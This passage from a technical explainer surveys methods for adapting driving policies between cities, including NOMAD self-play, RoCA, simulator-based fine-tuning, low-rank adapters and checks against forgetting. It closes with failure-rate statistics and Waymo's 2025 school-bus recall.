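The scene generator places cars on the lanes of a piece of the Singapore map, facing the direction of traffic. It draws the number of cars from the city's typical traffic density and their speeds from a range around 85% of the speed limit. Each moving car gets a goal further along the connected lanes, on average nine seconds away at its starting speed, which is 90 metres for a car at 10 m/s. The policy trained on 25,600 scenes, eight for each of 3,200 pieces of the map.

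The experiment used slightly more than a map. The map data lacked speed limits, so Wang and colleagues substituted the highest starting speed recorded on each piece of road. They also estimated traffic density from Singapore recordings. Engineers could use posted limits and traffic counts instead. Moderate errors in the density estimate barely changed the results, although large ones clearly lowered success.

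The generated traffic is not much like real traffic. In a typical generated scene, all the cars are moving at the start, compared with half in the test scenes, and the nearest other car is 124 metres away instead of 27. A classifier could tell generated scenes from test scenes almost perfectly, so the policy cannot have done well merely by practising on copies of the test traffic.

All of nuPlan's Singapore scenes, however, come from one district, one-north, and the training and test scenes share its streets. This matches the intended use, in which engineers have the map in advance, but the result covers only that mapped district, not Singapore as a whole.

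#### The objective

Self-play uses PPO with the same reward as the 15-minute experiment. NOMAD adds a penalty and maximises

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^{0}(\cdot \mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is PPO's usual objective. The second term keeps the new policy $\pi_\theta$ close to the source policy $\pi^0$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

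$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

which is zero if both policies give every action the same probability, and large if the new policy has dropped actions that the old one favoured. NOMAD averages the divergence over the $H$ steps of a scene and multiplies it by $\lambda = 0.08$.

Suppose the source policy moves right with probability 99% and left with probability 1%. If the new policy gives each move 50%, the divergence is 0.64. If it moves left 99% of the time, the divergence is 4.50. Multiplying by $\lambda$ gives penalties of 0.05 and 0.36. The penalty is therefore small for adding a new behaviour but much larger for abandoning an old one, which is worthwhile only where it earns enough reward. PPO's clipping alone would not have this effect. With a larger $\lambda$, the policy drove more like a human but reached fewer goals.

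Training took 72 GPU-hours on A100s. It ran for 1 billion steps, which is about three years of driving time and nearly 50 times the estimated number of steps in the 15-minute run.

### What improved in Singapore

Wang and colleagues saved many versions of the policy during training and selected those with the best combinations of success and realism. Realism is a score from 0 to 1 for how well simulated driving matches recordings of local human drivers on nine features, such as speed, distance to other vehicles and leaving the road.

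| Policy tested in Singapore | Goals reached | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned in Boston, not adapted | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Cloned from 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD, selected versions | 87.3–94.3% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Self-play in Singapore from scratch | about 99% | 0.65–0.70 |
| Human driving, rounded to the available actions | 88.3% | 0.806 |

Some versions of NOMAD scored higher than the human recordings, but this doesn't mean they drive better than people. The recordings are replayed with each movement rounded to one of 256 values, and the small rounding errors add up, so some of the replayed cars miss their goals. Without rounding, the replay reaches every goal.

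Because the selection used the test scenes, it could have favoured versions that did well on them by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the selected versions on 800 further scenes, and the success rates were close to the original ones.

Adaptation cut the share of episodes in which cars failed to reach their goals from 57.7% to 7.7%, and 70% of that improvement came from fewer cars leaving the road. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9% of episodes, those that involved a collision from 3.9% to 0.7%, and those in which the car ran out of time from 20.5% to 6.5%. In an example on the Wang and colleagues project page, the Boston policy drifts off a narrow Singapore road, while the adapted policy stays in the middle of its lane.

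#### Collisions that count as successes

As in the 15-minute experiment, a car that hits another car or leaves the road but still reaches its goal counts as a success. The breakdown of failures excludes these cases, so the fall from 3.9% to 0.7% does not measure the change in the overall collision rate. A buyer of such a policy would want to know what share of cars reach their goal without hitting anything or leaving the road.

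The reward also has no term for traffic rules such as stopping at red lights or driving on the correct side of the road. The policy learns to keep left in Singapore because the generator places cars and goals in lanes that follow left-hand traffic, and because cars on the wrong side meet oncoming traffic.

#### A city gap or a weak policy?

The rise from 42% to as much as 94% looks like the closing of a very large gap between cities. But the Boston policy was weak at home too, where it reached only 55.8% of its goals. A policy cloned from Singapore driving did no better in Singapore. The gain can be split at that local policy:

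$$\underbrace{45.0\text{ to }52.0}_{\text{NOMAD's gain}} = \underbrace{13.2}_{\text{local cloning}} + \underbrace{31.8\text{ to }38.8}_{\text{beyond local cloning}}.$$

Only 25–30% of the gain was needed to match a policy trained on local human driving. The rest exceeded what either cloned policy could do in its own city, which suggests that self-play was largely correcting weaknesses in the cloned policy.

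Wang and colleagues also trained the same cloned policy by self-play on recorded Boston scenes, then tested it in Singapore. Its success rose above the unadapted policy's but levelled off well below NOMAD's, and its realism hardly improved. General practice at driving therefore explains part of NOMAD's gain, and practice on Singapore's roads explains another substantial part. The paper shows these results only as a curve, so the exact split can't be calculated.

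The 13-point difference between the cloned policies probably understates the city gap for a good policy, because both cloned policies fail at basic tasks such as staying on the road. Once self-play has fixed those failures in Boston, the remaining failures in Singapore are more likely to be specific to Singapore.

The comparison is imperfect because the Boston runs used recorded scenes, while NOMAD used a larger, generated set. Running self-play on generated Boston scenes and reporting scores in both cities would separate the effect of the city from that of the scenes.

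Driving side seems to have only a small effect on performance. When Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore scenes so that traffic kept right, the unadapted Boston policy's success rate rose only from 42.3% to 44.0%. In the opposite direction, mirroring raised success from 36.7% to 38.2%. NOMAD's gains from Boston to Pittsburgh, where traffic also keeps right, were similar to those between Boston and Singapore. For this policy at least, mirroring the scene helps much less than training in the new city.

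#### What the source policy contributes

The 15-minute experiment lacked a comparison with a policy trained from scratch. In the NOMAD paper, such a policy reached about 99% of its goals after some 600 million steps, a higher rate than any selected version of NOMAD, so the Boston policy was not needed to reach goals in this simulator.

NOMAD's realism score stayed around 0.76, while the policy trained from scratch levelled off between 0.65 and 0.70. NOMAD's realism improved mainly because its cars obeyed the map better, and their score for this rose from about 0.55 to 0.87. Their score for speed, acceleration and turning fell from about 0.51 to 0.42 during self-play, so they moved less like human-driven cars even though overall realism improved.

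Wang and colleagues also tested how much human recordings from Singapore would have added. They trained a policy to imitate human driving in 3,200 local scenes, then gave it the same amount of self-play as NOMAD. This policy was only modestly better than NOMAD, which suggests that practice on the local map can replace most of the value of local recordings, at least in a simulator without cameras.

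#### Tests with other drivers

In the main test, NOMAD controls all the moving cars, so each one meets drivers that behave as it does. Wang and colleagues ran two checks on whether the policy depends on this. In one, the other vehicles followed their recorded paths, and success fell but stayed far above that of the unadapted policy. Success may have fallen because recorded cars do not make room for a car that merges in front of them.

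They also paired policies from five independent training runs with each other. The version with the highest success reached 94.3% of its goals both with its own copies and with the other runs' policies. This shows that a run does not develop conventions that only its own copies share. However, all five policies started from the same Boston policy and the KL penalty kept them close to it, so they are probably much more alike than human drivers are. Neither test includes people who react in their own way.

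The remaining failures seem to come from gaps in the map. The policy sometimes waited too long beside rows of parked cars, because the map didn't mark kerbside parking and the generator had never placed cars there. An engineer could add these parking areas before training. Local courtesies and informal signals are harder to add. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the adapted policies are ready for real roads.

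### Choosing local recordings with RoCA

A map cannot teach a camera policy what a city looks like. If recordings are available, engineers can fine-tune on them, and RoCA, by Yasarla and colleagues, aims to get more from fewer examples. They tested two planners on nuScenes in open-loop tests. The table gives path error and collision rate in Singapore for planners first trained in Boston:

| Adaptation | Human paths from Singapore | SparseDrive | VAD |
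|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.90 m, 0.17% | 1.25 m, 0.43% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | yes | 0.54 m, 0.11% | 1.19 m, 0.26% |
| RoCA | no | 0.71 m, 0.13% | 1.03 m, 0.19% |
| RoCA | yes | 0.49 m, 0.10% | 0.95 m, 0.18% |

Ordinary fine-tuning cut SparseDrive's error by 40% and VAD's by only 4%, so one planner's result is a poor predictor of another's. Unlike this version of VAD, SparseDrive receives the car's own motion as input, so part of its improvement may come from learning local speeds rather than local streets.

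#### How RoCA measures uncertainty

A planner of this kind condenses each scene into tokens, which are short lists of numbers. RoCA learns a library of 7,168 reference tokens in 112 groups of similar manoeuvres and pairs each one with a path from recorded driving. For a new token $e$, it picks a group and predicts a path with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that weights known examples by their similarity to the new case:

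$$\hat p = \bar w + \kappa(e,B)\,\kappa(B)^{-1}\,W, \qquad \sigma^2 = \kappa(e) - \kappa(e,B)\,\kappa(B)^{-1}\kappa(e,B)^{\top} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}.$$

Here $B$ contains the group's reference tokens, $\bar w$ is the group's average path, $W$ contains the differences between the group's paths and that average, and $\kappa$ measures similarity. The variance $\sigma^2$ is small if the new token resembles the references and large if it does not. With one reference token, similarities scaled from 0 to 1 and no noise, the variance is $1-\kappa^2$, so a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.19 and a similarity of 0.2 gives 0.96.

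RoCA uses these predictions in three ways. In the source city, they provide an extra training signal that makes the planner more robust. In the target city, they can replace missing human-driven paths, so the planner can adapt from images alone. Their variance also shows which examples from that city are worth labelling.

The RoCA paper says its weighting gives more importance to uncertain examples, but the printed formula divides the error by the variance, which gives them less. Anyone reimplementing RoCA should check the weighting.

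#### How much labelling it saves

Yasarla and colleagues fine-tuned SparseDrive on small shares of the Singapore training data, chosen either at random or by highest variance. The path errors in Singapore were:

| Training | Choice of examples | 5% of data | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | random | 0.89 m | 0.84 m | 0.82 m |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | most uncertain | 0.83 m | 0.82 m | 0.79 m |
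| RoCA | random | 0.71 m | 0.66 m | 0.63 m |
| RoCA | most uncertain | 0.67 m | 0.60 m | 0.56 m |

Singapore's training scenes last about 1.7 hours, so 5% is about five minutes of driving. With ordinary fine-tuning, the most uncertain 5% of examples reduced the error slightly more than a random 10%. The choice of examples mattered less than the training method. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on a random 5%, choosing the examples by uncertainty reduced the error by 0.06 metres, while switching to RoCA with random examples reduced it by 0.18. Some of RoCA's advantage probably existed before adaptation, since its training in Boston had already lowered the error in Singapore from 0.90 to 0.79 metres.

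Selecting examples with RoCA reduces labelling but not driving, because someone still has to record the full 1.7 hours before RoCA can find the five most informative minutes. This saves real work if people must check or annotate each example, but little if the car logs its own path automatically.

Yasarla and colleagues reported at ICML 2026 that their selection method also beat two other uncertainty measures, including disagreement within an ensemble of models. They added a closed-loop test in CARLA, where RoCA raised the driving score of the planner Orion from 77.7 to 80.4. That test did not involve a new city, so RoCA's evidence on moving between cities remains open-loop.

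### Fine-tuning on a policy's own simulated driving

Recordings from a new city show the situations human drivers encountered there, but not the ones the policy will encounter after its own mistakes. DAgger addresses this problem, and NOMAD avoids it through self-play, but a camera policy trained by self-play also needs images from positions where no recording car has been.

Gaussian splatting can supply such images near a recorded route. It rebuilds a street from camera recordings as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour, which a computer can then draw from slightly different viewpoints.

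#### Model-Based Policy Adaptation

*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this technique to adapt a planner without changing its parameters. The original planner first drives through nuScenes streets reconstructed in the HUGSIM simulator. At each step, the method rotates, stretches or slightly disturbs the planner's path, and the simulator shows what the cameras would record and whether the car crashes. The method keeps the drives with the highest rewards.

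From these drives, Lin and colleagues train two additional networks. An adapter proposes corrections to the planner's path. A value model $Q$ predicts how well each corrected path will turn out over the next 1.25 seconds, judging progress along the route, distance from it, collisions and speed. While driving, the system draws 20 corrections $\Delta a$ and adds the best one to the original path $a^{\text{base}}$:

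$$\hat a = a^{\text{base}} + \arg\max_{\Delta a}\, Q\left(a^{\text{base}} + \Delta a\right).$$

They trained these networks on about 290 scenes in Singapore, then tested on 70 of those scenes and on 70 in Boston that the networks had not trained on. HUGSIM's driving score runs from 0 to 100:

| Planner | Singapore, before and after | Boston, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 19.4, 66.4 | 22.2, 60.9 |
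| VAD | 31.9, 67.0 | 29.3, 61.2 |
| Latent TransFuser | 46.7, 60.0 | 41.9, 57.0 |

The test shows that corrections learned in Singapore also work in Boston, with a loss of only 3 to 6 points. The gains did not come from closing a gap between the cities, because the original planners scored about the same in both.

This seems to conflict with NOMAD's finding that practice in one city carries over poorly to another. A likely explanation is that the value model learned to follow a given route, which is much the same task in any city and one the original planners were bad at. In Boston, UniAD scored 60.9 with the value model, with or without the adapter. When Lin and colleagues removed the value model's term for progress along the route, the score fell to 5.1.

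The adapter helped more in ten scenes where other cars behave aggressively. UniAD's score there rose from 4.5 to 70.4 with the full method. The paper presents these scenes as out-of-domain, but Lin and colleagues' conference slides list them as Singapore scenes already seen in training, so only the aggressive cars were new.

Training took about six hours on a server with four A5000 GPUs, not counting the time to reconstruct the streets in simulation. The simulated images stay realistic only within about 0.6 metres of the recorded path, which is far less than the width of a lane. This kind of simulator can therefore teach a policy to correct a small drift, but not to return from the wrong side of the road.

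#### RoaD and its relatives

*RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a policy on its own simulated drives as if they were human demonstrations. An expert guides these drives, according to *Learning from Mistakes* (2026). The policy can then train by ordinary imitation, without a reward function, on states closer to those it will reach when it drives on its own.

*OPTED* (2026) identifies two problems with this approach in its own variant of RoaD. The guidance pulls the simulated drives towards the recorded path, so training still includes few of the policy's worst mistakes. The paths the policy learns to copy also come from hand-written rules, and some of them are unsafe. OPTED instead lets the policy drive freely and gets the correct path from a teacher that needs no images.

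With the same training budget, OPTED raised the score of one camera planner, LTFv6, from 26.5 to 41.8 and that of another, VaVAM, from 3.9 to 37.1. The RoaD variant did worse than OPTED but better than ordinary cloning. Because OPTED's developers built that variant, the results are stronger evidence that training on a policy's own drives helps than that OPTED is better than RoaD. The tuned planners were still far from roadworthy. In another of OPTED's tests, LTFv6 improved from 0.14 to 0.21 kilometres per infraction, which is still about five infractions per kilometre.

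Other groups apply the same idea with different safeguards. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in several rounds of simulated driving and retraining. It discards everything after a car's first infraction and, in nuPlan scenes, states more than 4 metres from the recorded path. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) improves SimLingo with expert corrections in states that SimLingo had reached. The method needs CARLA to create those states and their images, so engineers cannot apply it directly to real recordings.

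### What low-rank adapters change

Fine-tuning a large model normally changes all its parameters. A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Training then changes $r(d+k)$ numbers instead of $dk$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and $r = 16$, that is about 131,000 instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%.

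Changing only a small share of a model's parameters mainly saves memory. A common training method stores a gradient and two running averages for each parameter it changes, which takes 12 bytes at standard precision. The driving models that *OPTED* compares have up to 10 billion parameters. Changing all 10 billion would take 120 GB for these values alone, while changing 0.8% would take about 1 GB. A company could also store one small correction per city and keep a single copy of the main model.

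The saving in time is smaller, because every training example still has to pass through the full network. Low-rank adapters do not reduce the cost of recording local driving or running a simulator, and there is little reason to use them for a small network like NOMAD's. They may also be too restrictive when a city requires very different behaviour, but none of the city-transfer experiments described here tested this. The adapter in Model-Based Policy Adaptation is a separate network that corrects the planner's output, not a low-rank adapter.

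### Adaptation by companies

Companies testing on public roads face the same choice between driving without local data and collecting it. Wang and colleagues cite Wayve's experience that a large model can drive without further training in cities similar to those it learned from, but needs data from local human drivers where traffic is very different. They also cite an April 2025 Reuters report that Waymo would begin in Tokyo by collecting data on test rides with human drivers.

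They give no hours of data or weeks of work for either company, so these cases cannot be compared with the experiments. A company's timetable would also include mapping, recording, labelling and safety tests, and training may be a small part of it.

### Comparing data, time and results

| Case | Change | Data from the new setting | Computing | Elapsed time | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
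| Self-play fine-tuning (Cornelisse and colleagues) | Goals behind the cars | 13 scenes, no human driving | about 21 million steps (estimate) | 15 minutes | 53.5% to 100% of goals |
| NOMAD | Boston to Singapore | map, speeds, traffic density | 1 billion steps, 72 GPU-hours | 3 days if run on one GPU | 42% to 87–94% of goals |
| NOMAD | Singapore to Boston | map, speeds, traffic density | 1 billion steps, 72 GPU-hours | 3 days if run on one GPU | 37% to 72–89% of goals |
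| Ordinary fine-tuning, SparseDrive | Boston to Singapore | 1.7 hours of recorded driving | – | – | path error 0.90 m to 0.54 m |
| RoCA without human paths, SparseDrive | Boston to Singapore | images from 1.7 hours of driving | – | – | path error 0.90 m to 0.71 m |
| RoCA with selected examples, SparseDrive | Boston to Singapore | 5 labelled minutes out of 1.7 hours | – | – | path error 0.90 m to 0.67 m |
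| Model-Based Policy Adaptation, UniAD | Tuned in Singapore, tested in Boston | none from Boston, 290 Singapore scenes | four A5000 GPUs | about 6 hours of training | driving score 22 to 61 |

A dash means the figure is not available for that case. The rows are not a ranking, because the success rates and driving scores come from closed-loop tests and the path errors come from open-loop tests. NOMAD and the 15-minute experiment also use no cameras, so their policies did not have to adapt to the appearance of new streets.

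The scores before tuning differ just as much. The backward-goal policy was excellent at ordinary driving, whereas NOMAD's cloned policy and the original UniAD were weak even in familiar places and had more to gain from any extra practice. The tests also differ in how new they were to the tuned policy. The 15-minute result was measured on the same scenes used for tuning, NOMAD's in new traffic on roads it had practised on, and UniAD's on streets in another city.

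The times cover only training, not drawing the map, recording the 1.7 hours of data or rebuilding the streets. For an engineer starting with none of these, that preparation could easily take longer than the three days of self-play.

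## Checking a fine-tuned policy

The training times in these experiments don't include checking whether the tuned policy drives better. An engineer should test it on new scenes of the kind used for tuning, then on the old scenes, on small variations of both, among other drivers, and finally on real roads with a person ready to take over. This order puts the quickest tests first. A simulator can show within minutes that a policy has only memorised its tuning scenes, before anyone has to sit in a car with it. If a later test leads to more tuning, the engineer should repeat all the checks.

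### New scenes of the same kind

A clean result on a few new scenes is compatible with a surprisingly high failure rate. Suppose a policy fails in a share $p$ of all scenes of some kind, and the tester draws $n$ of them independently. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

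If the true failure rate were higher than this, a clean test would happen less than one time in 20.

| Scenes, all without failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Even if Cornelisse and colleagues had tested their policy on 13 new scenes with goals behind the cars, and every car had succeeded, they could not have ruled out with 95% confidence that it fails in about one such scene in five. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is at most 1% takes 299 scenes without a failure, or 473 if one scene fails. The tester has to fix the number of scenes in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the upper limit on the failure rate too low.

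The scenes also have to be independent. Two cars in one scene share the same road and traffic, and ten scenes from one junction share its layout, so a policy that can't handle the junction may fail in all ten. Counting cars instead of scenes, or scenes instead of places, makes the test look larger than it is.

The bound does not hold for scenes used in tuning, however many there are. The formula works because a policy with a higher failure rate is less likely to complete $n$ scenes without failing. If the policy trains on those scenes until it succeeds in all of them, it is certain to pass them whatever its failure rate elsewhere.

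Choosing between versions of a policy also uses up test scenes, because the chosen version may have passed them by luck. Suppose an engineer has ten versions that each fail in 10% of scenes, and tests them all on the same 13. Each version has a 25% chance of passing all 13. If their failures were unrelated, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did, and the engineer would pick that one. Versions saved from a single training run share many of their failures, so the effect is smaller in practice. The engineer can check the chosen version by testing it again on scenes that weren't used to choose it, as Wang and colleagues did with 800 further scenes.

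### Old scenes and forgetting

Forgetting occurs because the policy uses the same parameters for old and new scenes. Each update reduces the error on the tuning scenes. If none of those scenes contains a pedestrian, an update can weaken the policy's braking for pedestrians without increasing the error on them.

To measure forgetting, the tester should run the original and the tuned policy on the same set of old scenes, none of them used in training, and list the scenes where the result changed. Suppose the original solves 910 of 1,000 scenes and the tuned policy solves 905. The tuned policy may have lost five scenes and gained none, or lost 60 and gained 55. The average is the same either way, but in the second case the policy drives quite differently, and the 60 lost scenes may have something in common. The tester should also score rare skills separately, since losing one entirely barely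 changes the average.

The simplest remedy is to mix old data into the tuning:

$$L(\theta) = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \alpha\,L_{\text{old}}(\theta),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the old scenes. Drawing scenes at random from the combined collection would not work for a small tuning set, because 13 new scenes among 10,000 old ones would make up 0.13% of the training. Giving each group half of every batch solves this but doubles the number of steps needed to practise the new scenes equally often. CounterPlay does something similar by continuing ordinary self-play alongside its new training. Mixing requires access to the old data, and it can't help if old and new scenes look alike to the policy but need opposite actions.

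Another remedy is to penalise departures from the old policy, as NOMAD does with its KL penalty. Wang and colleagues introduced the penalty to keep the driving human-like and to stop the policy from exploiting its simple reward. NOMAD computes it on what the cars observe in the target city, so a policy could stay close to its Boston behaviour on Singapore's streets and still drive differently in Boston. Computing the penalty on observations from the old city as well would protect performance there more directly. This needs no expert, because the old policy supplies the reference actions.

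Engineers can also freeze some of the layers, choosing which ones based on what is new. Rowe and colleagues adapted only the image-processing part of their planner, because the move from drawn boxes to real camera images changed how the scene looked but not how to drive in it. For a new manoeuvre, it makes more sense to freeze the image layers and train the later ones. A partly frozen policy can still lose old skills through changes to the layers being trained, so it needs the same retest.

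The strongest protection against forgetting is to leave the original policy unchanged and add a separate module for each region. LoRD, a 2025 method by Diehl and colleagues, adds small low-rank parts to a planner's output stage to adapt it from the United States to Singapore with less forgetting. AnyD, from 2023, takes location into account when it combines several expert modules. If the car uses a module only inside its own region, the policy stays the same everywhere else. The policy can still forget within the region, since a module tuned on Singapore's city streets may make it worse on Singapore's motorways.

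### Distorted features

Freezing the earlier layers may also help a policy on scenes very different from the tuning data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the last layer and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Full fine-tuning did better on data similar to the tuning data, but could do worse on very different data.

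Fine-tuning can make a policy worse in scenes unlike the tuning data. One possible explanation is that it changes the features of the tuning data more than those of other data, so the same last layer no longer fits both. Suppose the right amount of braking is $x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is the danger from cars and $x_2$ the danger from pedestrians. The pretrained layers compute $h = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, which is already ideal. A new last layer multiplies $h$ by $v$, which starts at 0.5. Training in small steps raises $v$ and $b_1$ together until $vb_1 = 1$, at about $v = 0.83$ and $b_1 = 1.20$. The tuning scenes contain no pedestrians, so $b_2$ stays at 1. After tuning, the car brakes correctly for other cars but with 83% of the right force for pedestrians.

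Training the last layer first, with the features frozen, raises $v$ to 1, and the policy brakes correctly for both cars and pedestrians. Full fine-tuning then has no error to correct, so it leaves the features unchanged. Kumar and colleagues found that this procedure, linear probing followed by fine-tuning, improved accuracy on both familiar and shifted data.

The problem should be milder for a driving policy that keeps its old output layer, because that layer already fits the features. The argument applies more directly when engineers attach a new planner to a pretrained image backbone, as Naeinian and colleagues did in 2026. Their results are mixed. When they moved a planner from Boston to Singapore, a backbone pretrained on general photographs worked better when trained with the planner than when frozen, but the best result came from a frozen backbone pretrained on driving images. Freezing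 preserves the backbone's features, which is useful only if they suit driving. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may also explain part of the difference.

### One shared policy for every region

Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically local-enhancement planner for large-scale autonomous driving*, argue against altering a shared policy for each new region. They think fine-tuning suits new tasks that are a simpler part of what the model already does. Drivers in different cities yield, merge and accept gaps differently, and no city is a special case of another. Fitting the parameters to one city can therefore make driving worse in another, and the conflicts multiply as the number of regions grows. They also object to keeping separate parameters for each region, because these take up memory and make software versions harder to manage.

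Their planner, DLE, keeps one set of parameters and changes an input instead. Before deployment, a network condenses short pieces of recorded traffic from each location into a few numbers that describe how vehicles there tend to move. DLE stores a histogram of these numbers in the map. On the road, the car looks up the histogram for its location and combines it with a graph of the nearby vehicles and lanes, and the policy plans from the result. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to use this regional information. The aim is that in every region $l$ it should do at least as well as a baseline policy $\pi_b$ without the information:

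$$V^{(l)}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \cdot, l)\big) \ge V^{(l)}(\pi_b),$$

where $V^{(l)}$ is the expected total reward in that region. Deng and colleagues report that DLE beat the baselines on safety and comfort in several CARLA regions with the same number of parameters. CARLA's traffic is simulated, so this is weak evidence that the stored numbers would capture the habits of real drivers.

The case for a regional input is strongest where regions require conflicting behavior, such as driving on opposite sides of the road, and weaker where cities have most things in common. In Naeinian and colleagues' NAVSIM tests, a single planner trained on four cities did much better in Pittsburgh and Singapore than the local planners. But that planner learned all four cities together, whereas Deng and colleagues are mainly concerned with adapting to one after another. Their objection about memory is weak for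 low-rank adapters, because these are small.

With DLE, only the new region would need testing, because adding its histogram changes nothing in the other regions. But the policy must already be able to use that histogram. If traffic in the new region is unlike any in training, the histogram is also an unfamiliar input, and retraining the shared policy to handle it would mean retesting every region.

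### Nearby variations

A policy can pass on new scenes and still depend on details those scenes happen to share. To check for this, the tester can shift the car's starting position by half a metre, turn it by ten degrees, or make an oncoming car arrive a second later. Paired routes like those in Fail2Drive show which of these changes causes a failure.

Some test variations should call for the behaviour the policy had before fine-tuning. For example, a policy tuned to make U-turns should also be tested in scenes where the goal lies ahead but the road first bends away from it. Otherwise the test won't show whether the policy turns round only when it should.

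Five starting positions, five headings and four arrival times give 100 versions of a single scene. These help the tester find where the policy starts to fail, but putting $n = 100$ into the formula would be a mistake because the versions are not independent scenes. If the policy handles all 100, the tester has learned a lot, but only about that one scene.

### Other drivers

A policy trained by self-play has practised only with copies of itself, so the tester should put it among recorded traffic, rule-based drivers, policies from separate training runs, and drivers who break the rules. No single kind of traffic is enough. Rule-based drivers, for example, are often too predictable, and NOMAD's success fell among recorded cars but not among policies from other training runs.

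The results for each kind of traffic need to stay separate, because an average could hide a serious weakness with one kind of driver. Bounding the failure rate at 1% for each of four kinds of traffic takes 299 clean drives per kind, or 1,196 in all. The tester can reuse the same 299 scenes for each kind.

### Supervised driving on real roads

More simulated drives make the estimate of the policy's failure rate in the simulator more precise, but they don't reduce the difference between the simulator and the road. The policy eventually has to drive a real car, at first on easy roads with a safety driver. Takeovers by the safety driver are an awkward measure of its performance, because once the driver brakes, nobody learns whether the policy would have braked a moment later. Engineers can rebuild the scene in a simulator and let the policy continue, but the result then depends on how closely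 the simulator matches the road.

The same arithmetic applies to distance. After $m$ kilometres without a crash, the 95% upper bound is about $3/m$ crashes per kilometre. Showing that a policy crashes no more often than San Francisco's ride-hail drivers, who had one crash per 24,800 kilometres, would take about 74,000 crash-free kilometres. Ten cars driving 200 kilometres a day could do this in just over five weeks.

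Serious crashes are much rarer. For an event that happens once in 100 million miles, the fleet needs to drive 300 million miles without one. In October 2025, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, said Waymo's driverless taxis were driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, 300 million miles would take almost three years. Strictly, the count applies to only one version of the software, and developers replace it far more often than every three years.

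A simulator can produce 300 million miles quickly, but only with the events its makers included, at the frequencies they assumed. Some rare crashes come from combinations that nobody thought of. Simulation is useful for finding failures and checking that a fix prevents them, but it cannot show how often the remaining failures occur on real roads. Developers have to release new versions before they have enough real miles, so they rely on more frequent events, such as minor collisions and traffic violations, and keep monitoring the policy after release.

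### Waymo's software fix for stopped school buses

Waymo had to judge such a fix in 2025, after its driverless taxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*).

#### What went wrong and what Waymo changed

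Waymo describes the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. Its software had long included features to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software could treat a car that was waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to make room. The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

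A change elsewhere in the software therefore caused the fault, a loss of old behaviour that retesting old scenes should catch. It is unclear from the filing whether Waymo retrained a network or changed another part of the software, but an engineer would have to test for the loss in the same way in either case.

Waymo developed a fix in October, validated it, and installed it between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over waiting for a school bus. This change needs a retest too, because the cars still have to clear the way for ambulances. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

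#### Violations after the update

On 20 November, the Austin school district wrote to Waymo that it had recorded 19 school bus violations by the company's vehicles since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo gave assurances on 5 November that software updates were in place (Austin ISD, 2025). These five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet. The recordings run only to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo was still installing the update then.

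Later violations are better evidence, and they show that the update had not eliminated the problem. The district had counted a 20th violation by 1 December, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

It is harder to tell from Austin's figures whether the update had reduced the problem. The district's letter gives an average of 1.5 violations a week before the update. About eight weeks passed between the end of the installation and 12 January. If five of those were school weeks, the old rate would have produced 7.5 violations, but the district recorded five. Even if the rate hadn't changed, five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

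Waymo had better data because it knew how often its cars met school buses. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that its chief safety officer spoke of thousands of encounters a week. If there were 3,000 a week and one ended in a violation, a test of 299 encounters would miss the problem about nine times in ten. In early December, Waymo tested two cars for four hours with seven buses in a district parking lot. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes a district official as saying that two or three more violations followed the test.

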